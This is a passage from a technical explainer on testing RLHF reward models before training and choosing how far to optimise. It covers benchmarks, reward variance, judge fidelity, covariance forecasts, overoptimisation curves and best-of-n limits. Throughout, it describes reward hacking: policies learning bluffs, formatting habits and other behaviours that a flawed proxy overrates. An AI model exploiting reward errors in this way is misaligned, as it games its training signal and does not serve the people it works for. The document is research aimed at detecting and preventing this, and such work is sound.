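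The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers it was using to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees testing the model noticed its goblin references immediately.

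## Testing a reward model before training on it

OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' responses to a faulty reward only after models trained on that reward had reached users. The surest way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the result, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) describes a full training run as prohibitively expensive. Cheaper tests only examine how the reward model scores a set of responses. How much they can establish depends on which model wrote those responses and whether a more trusted judge has also scored them.

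### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The easiest test uses pairs of responses that people or a trusted judge have already compared, and that weren't used to fit the reward model. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a reward model that scores every better response 0.01 higher is as accurate as one that scores it 5 higher.

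Public benchmarks apply this test to many reward models at once. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics, safety and precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. About 70% came from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth area uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The best reward model averaged 84.1 over the six areas but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

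Any such benchmark is weak because other models wrote its responses. In training, the reward model scores what the policy writes, and that changes as the policy learns. The invented reward model from earlier, which overrates a rare bluff, shows how much this can matter. When both responses in a pair come from the base policy and differ in kind, it ranks 92% of pairs correctly. After training at λ = 0.1, bluffs make up 42% of the policy's responses, and the reward model ranks only 13% of pairs correctly, even though it still gives each response the same score as before.

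Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts the results of training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine capability tests. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 drafts, on a somewhat different set of tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
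| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, and matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Matched, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on a different model or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 | 49.2–56.4 |

Among the nine good, matched reward models, the benchmark score was almost no help in predicting how well the trained policy would perform. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model had the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest, 68.5, produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark did identify the reward models with reversed labels, the worst of which left the policy far below its starting point.

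In the last group, a higher benchmark score went with a worse policy in every case. The highest-scoring of all 17 reward models, at 72.6, produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely above where it began. Malik and colleagues built that reward model on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 but different fine-tuning. They therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

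Best-of-n results were much more predictable. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of choosing among 16 drafts. The drafts all come from an unchanged model, so the reward model never scores outputs from a model trained on its rewards.

Frick and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about accuracy. They scored reward models on 12 metrics across 12 domains and compared the scores with crowdsourced votes on language models trained with those rewards. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best.

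Both findings can hold, because the studies measured different things. Frick and colleagues judged their policies by human preference, which their best metric also measures, while Malik and colleagues used capability tests. The training differed too. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of responses. The policy then has little opportunity to discover new responses that the reward model overrates. Finally, accuracy can be the best of 12 predictors and still be too imprecise to rank reward models that are all fairly good.

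Two other studies try to make accuracy more informative. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, though some errors do no harm in training and a few even help. Swapping two poor answers, for example, matters less than ranking a poor answer first. Across three model families, weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy correlate better with training results, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of personal preferences predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks did, which suggests choosing test pairs by the same criteria used to judge the finished model.

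### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. If all its responses to a prompt score nearly the same, the training algorithm has little basis for making one more likely than another. Reward variance measures these differences and equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses to the same prompt. Estimating it requires only samples from the policy, without labels.

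Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance makes learning slow:

time to raise the average reward by a fixed amount ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is an average over the training prompts at the start of training, and the bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes for a small gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't recover quickly. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

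High accuracy does not ensure that a policy will learn quickly from a reward model, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model can rank every response correctly while giving nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training on such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as it scores one good response far above everything else.

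The right reward model also depends on the policy. Imagine two good responses to a prompt, A and B, and two reward models. One gives a high score only to A and the other only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second, and for a policy with the opposite habits the result is reversed. (The proofs of these two results use a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every response.)

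In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on reward models that differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself. They also trained it on the gold reward, and on a version of the gold reward with the same ranking but smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information.

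| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All training prompts use the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half do | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None do | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Gold reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate reward with small gaps between its scores than under less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the perfectly accurate reward with small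 gaps was deliberately included. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The table also shows why the source of the test pairs matters. The reward model trained on none of the policy's responses is 13 points more accurate than the one trained entirely on them when both are tested on other models' responses, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

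Variance indicates how fast a policy will learn, but a policy can learn the wrong thing quickly. If the invented reward model scored the bluff at 2 instead of 1, its variance would nearly quadruple and it would be far more dangerous. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance for every policy raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not benefit. In their main experiment, the proxies led early, but with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. A developer who finds low variance can expect slow training, but high variance doesn't show whether the target is safe. For best-of-n, where nothing is learned, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

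### Reasons as well as verdicts

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict, and that assessment can be tested too. Lai and colleagues compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

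The written assessments suggest why. In Lai and colleagues' illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one response is sympathetic while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but its reason is that the response has bullet points. A policy trained on many such verdicts could learn to add bullet points.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues gave a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, the correct answer for each pair and had it write a reference explanation. The same model then picked out the facts that decided the comparison and checked whether the judge's assessment mentioned them. On the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

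The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which a judge gives both a correct verdict and matching reasons. Across the judges tested, this score correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. For accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38.

These correlations come from about seven judges. Lai and colleagues trained four of them, two specifically to give matching reasons. The fidelity score was less reliable for ranking close competitors. Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts lowered its fidelity score on one benchmark from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy then trained with it did slightly better, at 59.4 against 59.1.

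The reference explanations are a weak point too. A pair can have more than one good explanation, and a judge fails the check if it gives a good one that differs from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the fewest mismatches of the judges tested, at 2% to 6%, but it also wrote the references and did the checking. Lai and colleagues did validate its checking against human annotators. A judge's written reason may also not be what produced its verdict. The test still gives a developer grounds to distrust a judge that is often right for reasons unrelated to quality. It doesn't work for a reward model that returns only a number. The nearest substitute in that case is to delete the suspect feature from the response and score the response again.

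### Agreement on the policy's own responses

If a more trusted judge can score some of the policy's responses before training, a developer can measure how well the proxy agrees with that judge on them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measure this with the advantage correlation. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for responses to the same prompt. Ye and Benton compute the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the judge's within each prompt, then average over prompts.

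Comparing responses to the same prompt matters because training also compares them that way. A proxy that gives high scores to every story about dragons and low scores to every story about tax might correlate well with an expert who also prefers dragons, but that agreement would be useless for training because the policy doesn't choose the topic.

The covariance identity for weak optimisation justifies the statistic. A small training step on the proxy reward changes the average expert reward in proportion to the within-prompt covariance between the two rewards, so the step raises the average expert reward if that covariance is positive.

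Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human experts. Measuring the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert scores, for example 16 responses to each of 60 prompts. Among proxies made in the same way, such as several grading rubrics for the same task, those with a higher initial correlation usually produced better policies.

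The correlation was less reliable for comparing proxies made in different ways. Some proxies given a few worked examples in their prompt had a high initial correlation, but the policy overoptimised them sooner than the rubrics. In later stages of one run, the expert reward sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. The justification assumes that training adjusts each response separately, but a real network update also changes the probability of many responses that weren't sampled.

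The correlation also declines as the policy learns, and it declined faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. One proxy, fitted only to the expert's numerical scores, lost most of its correlation within a few hundred steps, while another, which learned from the expert's full written assessments, kept it much longer. A single measurement before training could not have revealed that difference. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data varied noticeably, so their results are better evidence that these patterns exist than of how large they are.

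### Forecasting what the policy will learn

An overall correlation doesn't show which habits the policy will pick up. The same reasoning can forecast those habits one at a time. Take any feature f of a response that a program can measure, such as its length. A small training step of size η changes the probability of each response y as follows:

new p(y) ≈ p(y) × [1 + η × (r(y) − average r)]

Multiply by f(y) and add up over all responses. The average of the feature then changes by

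change in average f ≈ η × Cov(f, r)

where the covariance is again taken within each prompt and averaged over prompts. Features that go with high scores become more common, whether or not they cause those scores.

When a response either contains a failure or doesn't, the covariance equals the failure's frequency multiplied by the difference between the average reward of responses that contain it and the overall average. So a failure that scores above average becomes more common at first, even if good responses score higher. The invented bluff scores 1.0 and the average is 0.608, so a developer who sampled enough responses to see the bluff would have had a warning.

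*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on robots whose reward came from models that score camera images. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little and scored near the bottom.

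Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The rule predicts that training will make successes and wrong-drawer failures more common and feeble attempts less common, as happened. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded actual completion of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

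On a second task, stacking cubes, the policy mostly replaced one kind of stack with another, so the relevant comparison was between wrong and correct stacks, not the overall average. With that change, the rule predicted correctly in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. The check used 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. It covers only failures that someone has thought to label.

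Developers more often have a reward model already and want to know what will happen if they change it. Applying the formula to the new reward and the old one, and subtracting, gives

difference in average f ≈ κ × Cov(f, new reward − old reward)

Here κ stands for the total effect of many small steps. Suppose a policy writes four equally likely drafts with 0, 0, 4 and 8 headings, and a new reward model lowers their scores by 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance between the number of headings and the change in score is −0.55, so headings should become rarer. If the drafts have 300, 500, 400 and 600 words, the covariance with length is −12.5, so responses should get shorter too, although nobody intended to penalise length.

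Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this forecast in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, using the policies and proxies from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which some of them had also written. They started with six Qwen policies already trained for 600 steps and retrained the proxy into eight versions that gave more or less reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, a placebo, went through the same retraining with no intended change. They then trained each policy against each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs.

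Before any run, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all the reward models and recorded their forecasts. They compared the covariance forecast with a second forecast based on the deletion test, which measures how much a response's score drops when a program deletes a feature. The second forecast uses how much each edit changes that drop, and assumes that the policy reacts only to those changes.

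Two of the edits made responses so long that many hit the length limit, so Wang and colleagues excluded both edits from the main analysis under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had the same sign in every policy. The covariance explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length, and the rival method explained 50%. With the two excluded edits added, the figures would have been 83% and 15%.

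Nearly all of the difference between the two methods came from length, where the covariance explained 84% and the deletion test 7%. Increasing the reward for headings also raised the scores of long responses, which tend to contain headings, and a list of deletable features does not capture this effect. The effects of deleting features are not additive either. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.485. The deletion test is still the better way to find out which features a reward model rewards, but the covariance better predicts how a policy trained on it will behave.

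The 82% figure partly reflects fitting, because Wang and colleagues chose κ for each feature after seeing the results. In a stricter test, they kept those values and applied them to real upgrades, replacing the proxy with a reward model trained on more data or built on another model. The covariance then explained 66% of the changes and correctly predicted all seven consistent directions.

### How long the forecast lasts

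The same formula can forecast unsupported reward, the gap between proxy and gold reward, if that gap replaces the feature. This requires gold scores for the sampled responses, but it doesn't require guessing which habits the policy will exploit. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and the observed change in unsupported reward across the six artificial edits. RLOO and GRPO are training algorithms that compare each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and GRPO also divides the difference by the spread of the scores.

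| Training | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| RLOO, with the same initial spread of scores for every reward model | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly at first, but its ranking was nearly backwards by the end. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the ranking observed at step 25 was close to the reverse of the ranking at step 200. Forecasts of headings, lists and length were good throughout.

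For all three real upgrades, the forecast correctly predicted that unsupported reward would fall and gold reward would rise. It also ranked the upgrades correctly, both early and at step 200. A correct ranking of only three upgrades is modest evidence, but these are the changes developers make most often.

After seeing the reversal, Wang and colleagues looked for its cause. The policies moved furthest from their starting point when an edit cut the reward for headings, which they were already using heavily. By step 200, their use of headings had fallen two to three times as much as forecast. Unsupported reward rose most where the policy had moved furthest. None of the real upgrades had cut the reward for headings. In a new experiment to test this explanation, policies again moved further after a cut than after an equal increase, but the gold reward didn't fall with the distance, so the explanation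 is incomplete.

The incentive itself did change. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance 400 steps after a cut, it had doubled at one penalty weight and changed sign at another. The forecast applies to the responses the policy writes now, and nobody can yet calculate in advance how it will change as training changes the policy. All of these results come from one policy with 1.7 billion parameters.

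### A sequence of tests

A team with a candidate reward model could proceed as follows.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs that resemble the intended use, and reject candidates that do badly. For best-of-n, accuracy can also rank the rest. For reinforcement learning, prefer a reward model built from the policy's own starting model and trained on similar prompts.
2. Sample about 16 responses to each of 60 to 200 prompts from the current policy. Score them with the candidate, put the scores on a common scale and check that responses to the same prompt get clearly different scores.
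3. Have the most trusted judge available score about 1,000 of these responses, and compute the advantage correlation. If the candidate writes assessments, check its reasons on a sample of pairs as well.
4. Label the failures that would matter most, such as invented facts, and compare their average reward with that of the responses they could replace. Add prompts that provoke these failures if ordinary ones rarely do.
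5. If the candidate is to replace an existing reward model, compute the covariance of length, formatting, refusals and unsupported reward with the difference between the two models' scores. For GRPO, first divide each model's scores by their spread within the prompt.
6. Once training begins, repeat steps 2 to 5 on fresh responses at each checkpoint, and track the KL divergence from the starting policy. Do this sooner if the new reward model pays less for something the policy does often.

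In Wang and colleagues' project, all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training took less than 100 GPU-hours, while the reported training runs took about 2,950. Repeating the tests therefore adds little compute to a run, though if the trusted judge is a person, their time may cost more.

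## Deciding how far to optimise

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still fail under enough optimisation, so a developer has to decide when to stop training, or how many drafts to draw in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of what happens as optimisation continues, using the gold reward and smaller proxies described earlier. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

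### The curve and its peak

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Counting the base policy's gold reward as 0, the results followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong very close to that point.

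The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times this value of d. This table uses invented coefficients to show the arithmetic.

| | Best-of-n (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
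| --- | --- | --- |
| d at the peak | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats (n ≈ 147) | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Gold reward at half that divergence | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| Gold reward at twice that divergence | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses 5% to 9% of the gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses 8% to 17%, so stopping early is the cheaper mistake. (Best-of-n would need about 24 million drafts to reach 16 nats.)

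The peak is much harder to estimate for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because it depends exponentially on α/β. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to 7.4. For best-of-n, the same 25% increase, from 0.2 to 0.25, moves it only from 4 nats to 2.6.

### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with log n, whereas PPO's grew with about the square of the number of training steps. The table therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe for five times as long.

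KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with the reward. If a policy learns to open every response with a harmless phrase that the base policy would use one time in a million, that adds 13.8 nats and may leave both rewards unchanged. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO began with a larger gap between the rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward.

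The reward a method can gain at a given KL divergence has an upper limit, so we can measure how much KL a method wastes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this limit is σ × √(2 × KL) if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. At 4 nats, the limit is 2.8σ, and choosing the best of 147 drafts gains about 2.6σ on average.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, so in the experiments mentioned earlier, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit using samples from the base models, which had 1 and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit for every n up to 10,000, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) fell short at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The cause isn't known, but the researchers suggest that the training methods may use too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards may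 be badly calibrated. Reaching the limit with best-of-n takes a lot of computation, because the high end requires nearly 10,000 drafts per prompt.

The experiments measured the reward that each method optimised, so they don't show that best-of-n gives a better true reward. The invented case from earlier, with its full answers, thin answers and overrated bluffs, shows that the two can come apart. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.47 nats there. The exact optimum under a KL penalty gets more proxy reward from the same divergence, and much less true reward:

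| Method at 0.47 nats | Bluffs | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-4 | 8% | 0.712 | 0.821 |
| KL-penalised optimum | 21% | 0.731 | 0.686 |

The further the bluff scores above the other answers, the more likely the optimum makes it. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, and it can't make any response more than n times as likely as before.

### What moves the peak

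Larger proxies helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later.

The size of the policy mattered less, though only two sizes were tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

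More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula. Their argument treats training as a search for the best item in a pile. M comparisons mention at most 2M responses, so they can identify a good response only among those. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A divergence of K nats allows, roughly, a choice of the best among exp(K) drafts. Whichever of these is smaller limits the gain:

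gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the current prompt. The value of p represents how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't help, because the data contain no more information about which responses are good.

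Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. The divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them justifies about 0.7 more nats. The theory is less helpful for choosing the initial budget, because nobody knows p. Even with p = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the formula allows a useful budget of up to 12.2 nats, but the construction Aouad and colleagues use to show such gains are possible stops improving at about 6.1.

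They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best n up to 8,192 and recorded the gold reward there. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so it fit almost as well as √(log M). The two fits differed more for the larger proxies. These results concern the height of the peak, while the rule for setting the budget rests mainly on the theory, which assumes, as Marklund and colleagues' does, that one response's quality gives no information about another's.

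Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, at seven penalty weights each. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human ones rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

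Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n. So the evidence that the curves have a hump is much stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and the largest was the least prone to it. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, but in DPO the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of this built-in reward on held-out pairs predicted summary quality well. A developer using DPO therefore needs an outside judge to know when to stop training, just as one using PPO does.

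### Does the KL penalty protect?

Gao and colleagues tried several weights for the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. It only made the policy settle sooner, as stopping the run early would have done. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Later work suggests that the way the penalty is relaxed can affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, i rounds at weight λ end at the same policy as a single run at λ/i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/λ). Resets nevertheless gave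 better results than a penalty that was weaker from the start or one that was weakened each round. The suggested explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model was still reliable in the previous round.

Whether a penalty can work even in principle depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as quality plus error and ask how cheaply a policy can exploit the error alone. Take a threshold t, and a policy that copies the base policy except that it raises the share of responses with an error above t to 10/t. Those responses add at least 10 to the average proxy reward, because each contributes more than t. The KL divergence is approximately

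(10/t) × log[(10/t) / P(error > t)]

where P is the probability under the base policy. The result depends on how fast P shrinks as t grows.

| Threshold t | Share of responses exploiting the error | KL if P = 1/t³ | KL if P = exp(−t) | KL if errors are normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

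A distribution is heavy-tailed if P shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as 1/t³ does. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the divergence falls towards zero as the policy exploits rarer and larger errors. Such a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence, while 99.99% of its responses are ones the base policy would have written anyway. (The chi-squared penalty described earlier does increase with t for such a policy.) Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but it is milder than the catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe, because the model only fails to improve.

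If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, any limit on KL divergence also limits how much the policy can gain from them. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are also independent of quality, and quality is itself light-tailed but has no upper bound, the true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 1.9 points above the average, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add about 0.02 to the average reward. They found no clear evidence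 of heavy tails for either model, though the search covered a tiny part of the space and light-tailed scores don't strictly guarantee light-tailed errors.

The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which should not have happened if the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. For example, suppose quality is normally distributed, and the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but their size depends on quality. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then belong to middling responses, so selecting hard enough on the proxy brings average quality back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues also mention the possibility that the errors in Gao and colleagues'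 proxies were instead heavy-tailed.

Capping the proxy reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure because it prevents enormous errors. But a cap does harm where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. A cap also does nothing about errors that depend on quality. A developer can find those only by comparing the proxy's scores for the highest-scoring responses with those of a better judge.

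### How many drafts best-of-n can stand

The same questions arise for best-of-n, where there is now more theory about what limits n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares its output with that of a better target policy. The paper's main quantity is coverage, which is the target's probability of a response divided by the base policy's, averaged over the target's responses. If the target writes only correct answers, and the base policy writes those answers 1% of the time, the coverage coefficient C is 100. A lower C means that good responses are easier to find.

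Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy over the base policy's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the target is at most

C/n + ε × √n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because more drafts make a good one more likely. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as before. The mean squared error over the selected responses is therefore at most n × ε², so the average error is at most √n × ε.

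Huang and colleagues show that for any n there are cases where the loss is close to the bound, so the growth isn't an artefact of a loose proof. Suppose ordinary responses are worth almost 1 and the proxy scores them correctly, but 1% of responses are worth 0.5 and the proxy scores them at 1. Then ε is only 0.05. Among 100 drafts, at least one is overrated 63% of the time, and best-of-n picks one of these whenever it can. The average loss is 0.32, against a bound of 0.5.

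Because n decides both how widely best-of-n searches and how hard it leans on the proxy, it can't be raised for one purpose alone. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampler separates the two. It draws n responses and gives each the weight

weight = (proxy reward − cutoff) / b, or 0 if that is negative

with the cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1. It then picks a response at random in proportion to the weights. The setting b limits how far the sampler can favour any response. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1/b when b is small, however many drafts it sees. This is the exact solution for training with a chi-squared penalty, carried out with no training. More drafts make the sampling more accurate but no greedier.

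The invented case shows the difference:

| Method | Full answer | Thin answer | Bluff | Mean true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One draft | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.737 |
| Best-of-4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.821 |
| Best-of-16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.679 |
| Best-of-100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.206 |
| Pessimistic sampler, b = 0.11, many drafts | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.824 |

On real tasks, the benefit depended on the reward model. The next table shows the change in one small language model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, in per cent, relative to a single draft. The margins of error are about one point.

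| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic sampler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

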